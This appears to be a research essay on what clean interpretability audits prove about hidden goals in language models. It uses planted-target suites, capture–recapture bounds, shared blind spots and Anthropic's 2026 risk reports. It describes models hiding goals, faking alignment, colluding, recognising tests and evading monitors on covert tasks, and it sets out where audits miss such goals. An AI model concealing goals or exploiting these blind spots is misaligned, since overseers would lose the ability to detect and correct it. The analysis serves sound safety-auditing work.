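AuditBench's 56 models contain only 14 behaviours, with four versions of each. If a tool that detects one version usually detects the other three, the effective number of targets is nearer 14 than 56. A perfect score would then leave up to a 2.1% probability of a hidden goal. To reach 99.9% confidence that there is no hidden goal, using the upper bound on the miss rate, an auditor would need to catch all of about 332 independent targets.

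The effective number could be even smaller than 14. AuditBench's four versions come from four training recipes, and success varied greatly between them. If a goal's detectability depends mainly on the training recipe and not on the goal's subject, the suite contains only four independent examples, and the upper bound on c is 53% even with a perfect score.

A single shared failure would also weaken the result. If all the tools missed the same one of 14 independent targets, the upper bound on c would rise from 19% to 30%, and the probability of a hidden goal could be as high as 3.2%.

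### Goals that no tool has ever found

Instead of planting targets, auditors could try to use the hidden goals they have already found in ordinary models to estimate how many their tools all missed. Suppose two tools have found 36 such goals between them: 18 with both tools, 12 only with the first and 6 only with the second. If the tools' misses are independent, about 12 × 6/18 = 4 further goals escaped both. But the 36 findings fit equally well with 16 goals having escaped, which is the estimate if the second tool's odds of finding a goal are four times as high when the first tool has found it.

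Ecologists call this method capture–recapture, because they use it to estimate animal populations from repeated trapping. *drpop* (2021), which describes software for such estimates, explains that an analyst with two lists of captures must assume some form of independence between them. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (2021) explains that, with any number of lists, every estimate needs an assumption that the data cannot test, and that models that fit the data identically can give arbitrarily different totals. It recommends publishing no estimate if the analyst cannot find an appropriate assumption.

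Link showed in the 2003 paper discussed earlier that repeated trapping doesn't solve the problem. Holzmann, Munk and Zucchini replied in *On Identifiability in Capture–Recapture Models* (2006) that the data determine the population size if the analyst knows which family of distributions the capture probabilities follow. Three trapping occasions are enough for a beta distribution, and four for a mixture of two groups.

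Link responded, alongside their paper, that ecologists usually choose the family for convenience. Suppose they trap on four occasions and catch 65 animals: 28 once, 18 twice, 12 three times and 7 every time. A mixture of two groups fits these counts exactly and implies that about 20 animals were never caught. A beta distribution also fits exactly but implies that about 63 were never caught.

About 20 is also the smallest number of uncaught animals consistent with the 65 captures under any distribution. There is no largest number, because animals that never enter a trap leave no record. Farcomeni and Tardella (2012), in *Identifiability and inferential issues in capture-recapture experiments with heterogeneous detection probabilities*, found that if the analyst assumes no particular distribution, one standard estimate of the uncaught share converges to its lowest possible value. An auditor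 needs the highest possible value, since underestimating the missed goals makes a clean result look too reassuring. Holzmann and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that every animal can be caught. For an auditor, this would mean assuming that c is zero.

Medical researchers have similar trouble when they compare two tests for a disease and have no certain way to tell who has it. The results divide patients into four groups whose shares add up to one, so they provide only three independent numbers. Even if the tests' errors are independent, there are five unknowns: how common the disease is, and each test's rates of missed cases and false alarms. Allowing the errors to be correlated adds two more, one for the sick and one for the healthy. If surgeons have confirmed the disease in some patients, researchers can count how many of those patients both tests missed.

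Planted targets give an auditor the same advantage. The auditor knows what share of the targets went undetected in every run, so c for targets of that kind cannot exceed that share. The number of runs that missed each of the other targets lowers the limit further. The table assumes that c is really zero, that detection chances follow the Beta(1.4, 0.6) distribution used earlier, that the runs are independent for each target, and that the auditor has unlimited planted targets. It shows how large a blind spot the results would still allow.

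| Runs of each target | Targets missed every time | Largest c consistent with all the results |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16% | 12.5% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 6.7% |
| 10 | 2.4% | 0.56% |
| 16 | 1.3% | 0.18% |

These limits hold even if the auditor chooses the wrong family of distributions. Two or three runs leave room for a large blind spot, but 16 runs, the number AuditBench uses for each tool and model, leave very little room for one. With only 14 behaviours, the number of targets therefore limits the result much more than the number of runs. An auditor who already runs each target 16 times would usually learn more by spending a fixed budget on new targets than on further runs.

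### Do planted targets resemble real goals?

All these bounds apply to goals like the planted ones. Planted goals may be easier to find than real hidden goals, just as confirmed cases of a disease may be more advanced than the cases a doctor most needs to detect.

Developers usually create planted targets through narrow fine-tuning, or further training on examples that nearly all concern one behaviour. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, tested 33 models made this way. They ran each model and its original version on unrelated web text and averaged the differences between their activations on the first few words. Converting these differences into words often revealed the subject of the training. Adding them to the model's activations made the model write text resembling the training data.

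An AI agent that had this evidence and could ask the models five questions identified the general purpose of the training for 91% of the models. An agent that could only chat succeeded for 39%, even with 50 questions. The team found little or no such trace after broad training of the kind that turns a model into a chatbot. They concluded that the narrowly trained models had overfitted, learning to represent the subject constantly because every training example shared it. If real goals develop during broad training, tests on narrowly trained models could make white-box tools look much better than they are.

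Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the training recipe matters. They built 61 small models with three harmless planted behaviours, such as a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training so that models with the same behaviour displayed it about equally often. Each white-box tool's success still varied widely between recipes. Changing the order of the training data made little difference, so chance variation in training probably doesn't explain the result.

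One recipe added the behaviour during the preference-training stage of the model's original training, in which a model learns to favour better answers over worse ones. The team considered this more realistic than adding the behaviour afterwards, and the resulting models were often among the hardest to interpret. The team also trained new models to imitate the answers of models with a planted behaviour. Activation oracles identified the behaviour 16.3% of the time in these imitators, compared with 41.1% in the directly trained models.

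At those rates, one search with an activation oracle that found nothing would lower the probability of a hidden goal from 10% to 6.1% if real hidden goals resembled those in the directly trained targets, but only to 8.5% if they resembled those in the imitators. Both kinds of model display the behaviour about equally often, so an auditor couldn't tell which figure applies by measuring how often a model displays it.

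Planted targets can also be too hard to read. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that training often damages a model's other abilities. They retrained 80 models that had a hidden decision rule, such as when to recommend buying a car, using a method that preserved more of their general ability. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general knowledge and conversation improved most. In 19 models from Szablewski and colleagues' suite, the logit lens's success correlated with general knowledge at 0.76. A damaged target might therefore make the logit lens look worse than it would on a normal model.

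Mistakes in building a suite can affect many targets at once. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some of their original KTO models, after answering, went on to write the user's next message themselves. This happened in about a fifth of the audit transcripts they sampled. They traced it to an error in the training data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. If they had not noticed, the fault could have changed several tools' results on the same models and distorted any estimate of how often the tools miss the same targets.

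In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence that success on planted targets may not carry over to unplanted ones. They searched for odd behaviour in ordinary language models, then edited the prompts to find its cause. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 replies when the function's parameters were called "max" and "min", but in only one of 30 when they were called "a" and "b".

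The team then asked an AI agent to predict whether a particular edit would change the behaviour. Sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and a tool that translates activations into sentences did not improve its predictions over reading the conversation alone, although all three kinds of tool had helped auditors find planted behaviours. The team thinks this is because a planted behaviour often appears in the activations as a concept unrelated to the prompt, whereas an ordinary behaviour has its cause in the prompt. The tools usually detected both the cause and the behaviour, but rarely the connection between them.

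This test differs from an audit for hidden goals because the models weren't concealing anything, and the agent had to predict the cause of a known behaviour instead of discovering an unknown one. A real hidden goal might still produce an out-of-place concept, as planted behaviours do. But the results show that an auditor can't assume a tool's detection rate on planted targets will hold for behaviour that nobody planted.

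### Improving the suite and the bound

Varying the training recipe makes an estimate depend less on the peculiarities of any one recipe. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend this because nobody knows which recipe best matches the difficulty of auditing future models. Szablewski and colleagues suggest including models that imitate preference-trained models. These imitators are easy to make and particularly hard to interpret.

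Mixing unrelated text into the training data is a less dependable remedy. Minder and colleagues found that it greatly reduced the readable traces, but some models then learned the planted material less well. Szablewski and colleagues tested activation oracles on eight pairs of models, with one model in each pair trained with mixing and the other without. Mixing made the behaviour harder to find in two pairs, made it easier to find in two, and made no difference in four.

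Wang and colleagues recommend checking each target before using it. It should show the behaviour when the trigger is present but not otherwise, keep the original model's general abilities, and produce normal-looking text and activations. They also suggest averaging the trained model's weights with the original's, which can reduce side effects while keeping much of the behaviour. An auditor should make these choices before seeing which targets the tools miss, because discarding difficult targets afterwards would make c look too small.

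Auditors can also build targets to break an assumption that their tools share. For probes, sparse autoencoders and steering, one target could be a concept that no single direction represents, like the exclusive-or example of lying. Another could be a behaviour that none of the standard prompts activates. The auditor would need to confirm that the target has the intended property, for instance by checking that a linear probe fails even with correct labels.

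These targets can provide a separate bound on the miss rate for one kind of goal, but they are deliberately unusual, so the auditor shouldn't count them as a random sample of possible goals. If the tools caught all of 20 independent targets that no single direction represents, the 95% upper bound on the share of such goals they miss would be 14%. If such goals made up 10% of all possible hidden goals, they would add at most 1.4 percentage points to c, compared with 10 points if the tools could find none of them. The 10% figure has to come from other evidence about how models store goals, because the experiment doesn't measure it.

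Nobody can plant a kind of goal that they have not thought of. Let u be the probability that a real hidden goal, if present, is of a kind the suite doesn't represent, and let b be the upper bound on c for the kinds it does represent. In the worst case, the tools miss every goal of an unrepresented kind, so

c ≤ u + (1 − u)·b.

With 56 independent targets, all caught, b is 5.2%. If u is 10%, c could be as high as 14.7%. Starting from p = 0.10, the probability of a hidden goal could then still be 1.6% after any number of clean sweeps. More planted targets would shrink b but not u, so even an unlimited number would reduce that probability only to 1.1%.

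An auditor could get some evidence about u by asking a separate team to invent hidden goals without seeing the suite. If 3 of the team's 20 goals were of kinds missing from the suite, 15% would be a reasonable starting estimate of u. It would probably be too low, since the two groups are likely to overlook some of the same kinds of goal.

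## How should an argument that a model is safe count several clean searches?

Developers rarely rely on clean searches alone when they argue that a model is safe. They also cite its training, its behaviour in trials and the record of earlier models, and they treat agreement between these sources as a reason for more confidence. Agreement justifies less added confidence if the sources could all be wrong for the same reason.

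### Arguments with two legs

Safety engineers call an argument two-legged if it supports one claim in two ways. One leg might be a long run of tests without a failure, and the other a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification. The testing leg assumes that the tests resemble real use, and the proof leg assumes that the specification is right. In *Multi-legged arguments*, Bloomfield and Littlewood (2003) compared such arguments to systems in which two differently built programs back each other up. A second leg helps if its assumption can hold when the first leg's assumption fails.

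Suppose that each leg proves the claim whenever its assumption is true. The claim can then be false only if both assumptions are false, so

P(claim false) ≤ P(first assumption false) × P(second assumption false, given that the first is).

If an engineer has 10% doubt about the assumption behind each of two clean searches, and the assumptions are unrelated, the remaining doubt that a hidden goal is absent is at most 1%. If the second assumption always fails when the first does, the limit stays at 10% and the second search adds nothing. If half of the doubt about each search comes from a 5% chance that a shared assumption is false, the limit is 5.3%, and more searches that share the assumption can't bring it below 5%. A probe and a sparse autoencoder share an assumption in this way, because both assume that the model stores the goal as a direction.

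Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The use of multi-legged arguments to increase confidence in safety claims for software-based systems*, modelled an argument with two legs, testing and verification. In one plausible example, adding the second leg cut the doubt to a third. In other examples, adding an entirely favourable second leg lowered overall confidence.

A perfect record can even be evidence that two safeguards tend to fail together. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *Assessing the Reliability of Diverse Fault-Tolerant Systems*, considered a two-program protection system that fails only if both programs fail. Long experience has established that one program fails once in 1,000 demands and the other once in 2,000, but nobody knows how often they fail together. The assessor begins by treating every possible joint failure rate as equally likely, with a median of 0.00025.

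The system then handles 10,000 demands without failing. An assessor who sees only that result lowers the median to 0.00007. An assessor who also sees that neither program failed raises it to 0.00042. Programs with those failure rates should have failed on about 15 demands if they never failed together, but on about 10 if the better program failed only when the other did. A record with no failures is therefore more likely if the programs fail together.

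The same can happen with planted targets. Suppose auditors already know that two tools each miss 30% of targets, and each tool then finds all ten targets in a new test. That result is about 35 times as likely if the tools always miss the same targets as if their misses are independent. If the auditors were unsure of the 30% figure, the result would also suggest that the tools miss fewer targets than the auditors had thought. Littlewood and colleagues report that researchers have found no simple upper limit for the correlation between two programs' failures, so engineers have to assess the pair as a whole.

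### Doubt about the argument itself

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, examined calculations that give a disaster a very low probability. Such a calculation gives the probability of the disaster if the argument behind it is sound. The full probability also has to include the chance that the argument is flawed:

P(X) = P(X | argument sound) × P(argument sound) + P(X | argument flawed) × P(argument flawed).

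Ord and colleagues distinguished flaws in an argument's theory, in its model of the problem and in its calculation, and used the safety arguments for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, as their test case. In an audit, the theory might be that AI models store goals as directions, and the model of the problem might be that searches miss a goal independently of one another. A program that reads the wrong layer would be a flaw in the calculation.

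With a prior of p = 0.10 and a miss chance of m = 0.30, ten independent clean sweeps left a probability of 0.66 in a million that the model has a hidden goal. Suppose there is a 1% chance that this argument is flawed, and that if it is, the sweeps provide no evidence and the probability is still 10%. The overall probability is then about 0.1%, or 1,500 times the calculated figure, and more sweeps barely reduce it.

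A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, so the limit on confidence depends on the prior as well as the chance of a flaw. If the auditor had good reason to start with a probability of p = 0.001 that the model has a hidden goal, the same 1% chance of a flaw would contribute only one in 100,000 to the final probability.

Nobody knows how likely an unnoticed flaw is, but leaving the term out amounts to setting it at zero. The calculated figure of 0.66 in a million would be the larger of the two terms only if the chance of a flaw were below about one in 150,000, and few auditors could defend an estimate that low for a new method.

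A second argument can help. If it also had a 1% chance of a flaw, unrelated to any flaw in the first, the total would fall from 0.1% to about 0.001%. If a flaw in the first argument meant a 20% chance of a flaw in the second, the total would fall only to about 0.02%.

### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

Dung and Mai tried to identify shared flaws by inspection. They chose seven alignment techniques, which are ways of making a model safe, and seven conditions under which such techniques might fail. Three of the techniques are close to current practice: training on human ratings, training on AI ratings, and weak-to-strong training, in which a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model. The other four are debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge; representation engineering, which finds directions for concepts such as honesty and changes them; Scientist AI,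 a proposed system that explains and predicts but does not act; and iterated amplification, in which a person breaks hard tasks into parts for weaker AI systems.

| Condition | Techniques rated as exposed | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers won't or can't pay the cost of safety | Scientist AI, iterated amplification | Debate |
| Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human ratings, AI ratings, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
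| Models pretend to be aligned from early in training | Human ratings, AI ratings, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | None |
| AI systems collude | AI ratings, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Narrow training causes broad misbehaviour | Human ratings, AI ratings, weak-to-strong, debate | None |
| Judging a task is not much easier than doing it | Human ratings, AI ratings, weak-to-strong, debate | None |
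| Models generalise from alignment training in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI | None |

Dung and Mai consider it risky to rely only on the three techniques closest to current practice, because these share five of the seven conditions. They are more hopeful about combining debate with representation engineering, two techniques that share only the last condition in the table.

However, their paper is inconsistent about that condition. The table and detailed analysis treat dangerous generalisation as a weakness of representation engineering, because training with it might teach a model to deceive better, but the discussion describes pretended alignment as its only weakness. The recommended pair shares a way to fail only under the first account. Similarly, iterated amplification is rated in the table as not prone to pretended alignment or collusion, but the text says it may be prone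 to both.

The ratings are Dung and Mai's own judgements, and they call the analysis exploratory. Each rating also covers a whole family of techniques. Representation engineering stands in for all interpretability methods, so the table can't show whether a probe and a sparse autoencoder would miss the same goal. Dung and Mai mention that representation engineering might fail if important behaviours have no stable internal representation. This is close to the linearity assumption, but they don't include it among their seven conditions.

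The ratings also don't include probabilities, which matter more than the number of shared conditions. In their example of ten layers that each fail 10% of the time, suppose that one shared condition defeats every layer and occurs 1% of the time, while the layers otherwise fail independently. The chance that all ten fail is then about 1%, instead of the one in ten billion it would be if all failures were independent, even though the shared condition causes only one in ten of each layer's failures.

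Dung and Mai also cite work by Hubinger and colleagues, who planted a backdoor, a bad behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. They showed that three standard techniques could fail to remove it, even when combined.

### What Anthropic reported in 2026

Anthropic's 2026 documents show how one developer combines white-box checks with other evidence. The newest cover Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes them as the same underlying model with different safeguards.

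Anthropic used white-box tools to check whether Mythos 5.2's behaviour in its automated audit could be trusted. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge scored from 1 to 10 how far the model internally treated the situation as a test and let that affect what it did. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal evidence connected this awareness to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports these figures and objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour.

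That effect can reduce the number of transcripts that count as evidence. Suppose a hidden goal has an independent 5% chance of showing in each of an audit's 100 transcripts. If awareness of the test has no effect, the audit misses the goal 0.6% of the time. If awareness makes a random 43 transcripts useless, the audit misses it 5.4% of the time. If the model recognises a test in exactly the situations where the goal would matter, the audit always misses it. The 43% figure is compatible with all three cases, and the third would affect every other behavioural test that the model could recognise.

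In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the system card, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees with Anthropic that the risk from misalignment remains low, but describes the company's judgements about risk categories as ultimately "a function of vibes", formed after it has gathered a lot of data.

The September system card for Opus 5.5 also keeps the rating at low, and there Anthropic refers readers to its August risk report for the reasoning. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August sets out that reasoning as eight numbered claims. Claim 3 is that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". Four subclaims support it:

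| Subclaim | Evidence | How likely the misalignment is on that evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | Experience with earlier Anthropic models | Unlikely |
| 3.2 | Experience with training processes designed to be adversarial | Somewhat unlikely |
| 3.3 | The particular training processes used | Somewhat unlikely |
| 3.4 | The alignment assessment | Unlikely |

This argument combines four supporting arguments, and its conclusion is stronger than any one of them. They partly share at least one assumption. A clean record for earlier models and a clean assessment of the current one are reassuring only if the models could not have hidden a problem. Claim 1 supports this assumption, since it holds that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Anthropic lists as limitations of the report that these capabilities might be stronger than it believes and that models might recognise tests more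 often than it believes.

Some invented numbers show how much a shared assumption could matter, in this case the assumption that models cannot hide a goal. Suppose that if the assumption is true, each leg independently fails to reveal a hidden goal 20% of the time. Suppose there is also a 5% chance that it is false, in which case all four legs look reassuring even when there is a hidden goal. With a prior probability of a hidden goal of p = 0.10, four reassuring legs leave a 0.57% probability of one. Each leg misses 24% of hidden goals overall, so multiplying the four miss rates as if they were independent would put that probability at 0.04%.

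The system card for Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, updates this argument. Anthropic judged the alignment assessment to be somewhat weaker evidence for this model than for Mythos 5, because staff had used the new model less. It did not think this significantly changed its confidence in Claims 3 and 4, since "several convergent subclaims" support each one. The update does not quantify how much the subclaims depend on each other.

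It can be reasonable to lose little confidence when one leg weakens, but this does not show that the legs are independent. Suppose one of the four legs in the example misses 50% of goals instead of 20% when models cannot hide them. With the shared assumption, the probability of a hidden goal rises only from 0.57% to 0.59%, because nearly all of the remaining risk is that the assumption is false, which the leg never tested. If the four legs were independent, with the same individual miss rates, the probability would about double, from 0.04% to 0.08%.

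The same update includes evidence about the shared assumption. In a test of completing covert tasks without a monitor noticing, Mythos 5.1 succeeded in up to 22% of attempts. The earlier Mythos Preview succeeded in 15%, but against the weaker monitor used at the time. Anthropic concluded that Claim 1 was not significantly weaker. If that judgement were wrong, several parts of the safety argument would weaken together because they share this assumption.

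Anthropic has also made an adjustment similar to the one Ord and colleagues recommend. In August, after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations, it raised its estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It did so even though it believed its arguments probably still supported "very low". It therefore allowed for doubt that the arguments did not capture, but did not put a number on that doubt.

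The structure of the argument changed during the year. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February made two main claims about the state of its models, one based on prior expectations and the other on the alignment assessment. This resembles Bayes' rule, where the first claim provides the prior probability p and the second provides the search result. The prior expectations were based partly on experience with earlier models, so the argument may count the same evidence twice.

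For example, suppose an earlier model had a 10% chance of a hidden goal before its audit, and a new model has the same goal as the earlier one, or none if the earlier one had none. With a shared blind spot of c = 0.20, a clean sweep of the earlier model lowers the probability to 3.2%. If an auditor uses 3.2% as the prior for the new model and applies the usual 30% miss rate to another clean sweep, the result is 0.99%. The correct figure is 2.3%, because most of the goals that escaped the first sweep are ones the second can't detect either. The auditor would need to account for this changed mix of possible goals as well as the lower prior.

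### Defence in depth and unmeasured overlap

Defence in depth means using several safeguards so that a system stays safe even if some of them fail. Dung and Mai report that OpenAI lists it as a core principle of its approach to safety, that Google DeepMind appeals to it for the risk of misuse, and that the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda considers interpretability one layer of such a defence. They argue that defence in depth is better than looking for a single dependable technique, because no technique is reliable enough to prevent a catastrophe alone.

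An extra sweep does not have to be independent of the earlier ones to be useful. If it comes back clean, it lowers the probability of a hidden goal unless it misses every goal that the earlier sweeps missed, and the railway experiment showed that a different method can find many of those. Auditors can therefore benefit from a second method before anyone has measured its overlap with the first. They can also worry too much about shared blind spots, since scaffolded user sampling exposed Contextual Optimism when AuditBench's white-box tools did not help.

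The objection to treating repeated sweeps as layers is that people may conclude too much from them. Suppose a developer will release a model only if the probability of a hidden goal is below 1%. With a prior probability of p = 0.10 and a miss rate of m = 0.30, two clean sweeps just meet that standard if their misses are independent. If the sweeps share a blind spot of c = 0.20, no number of them would. A developer who assumed independence would release the model after the second sweep and might see no reason to look for a different method.

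Both cases can be right because they apply to different decisions. Auditors choosing which search to add need only a rough idea of which method is likely to find what the others missed. But when a developer uses the results to justify a release, the decision can depend on how much the searches' misses overlap, and an unmeasured overlap should count as a reason for doubt. Similarly, Dung and Mai would often favour research on a technique that fails in different circumstances from the rest over a more reliable one that fails alongside them.

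### What a report of clean sweeps should state

A reader can judge several clean searches only if the report includes enough information to recalculate the bound. The table gives an invented example of an audit with three tools, each of which missed 17 of 56 independent planted targets, or about 30%.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Methods | One sweep each with a probe, a sparse autoencoder and a chat-based tool, all clean |
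| Shared conditions | All three used the same 50 prompts and the same language model to interpret the output, and the first two assume that a goal has a direction |
| Joint misses on planted targets | 6 of 56 targets escaped all three tools, compared with 1.6 expected if the misses were independent |
| Resulting bound | The audit misses at most 20% of goals like the planted ones, with 95% confidence |

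The entry for methods should include every sweep the auditors ran, even those that raised an alarm they later dismissed. Otherwise a mixed record could look like a clean one. The conditions the sweeps shared show which new sweep would be most informative. In this example, new prompts and a different reader might help more than a second probe.

If 10% of possible hidden goals are of kinds the suite does not represent, the audit's overall miss rate could be as high as 28%. With a prior of p = 0.10, the probability of a hidden goal after the three clean sweeps could then be 3.0%. Multiplying the three miss rates would have put that probability at 0.3%.

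Since people disagree about the prior, the report should also state the result in a form that doesn't depend on it. A miss rate of at most 28% means the clean audit divides the odds of a hidden goal by at least 3.6. A reader who began at even odds could still assign a 22% probability to a hidden goal after reading the report.
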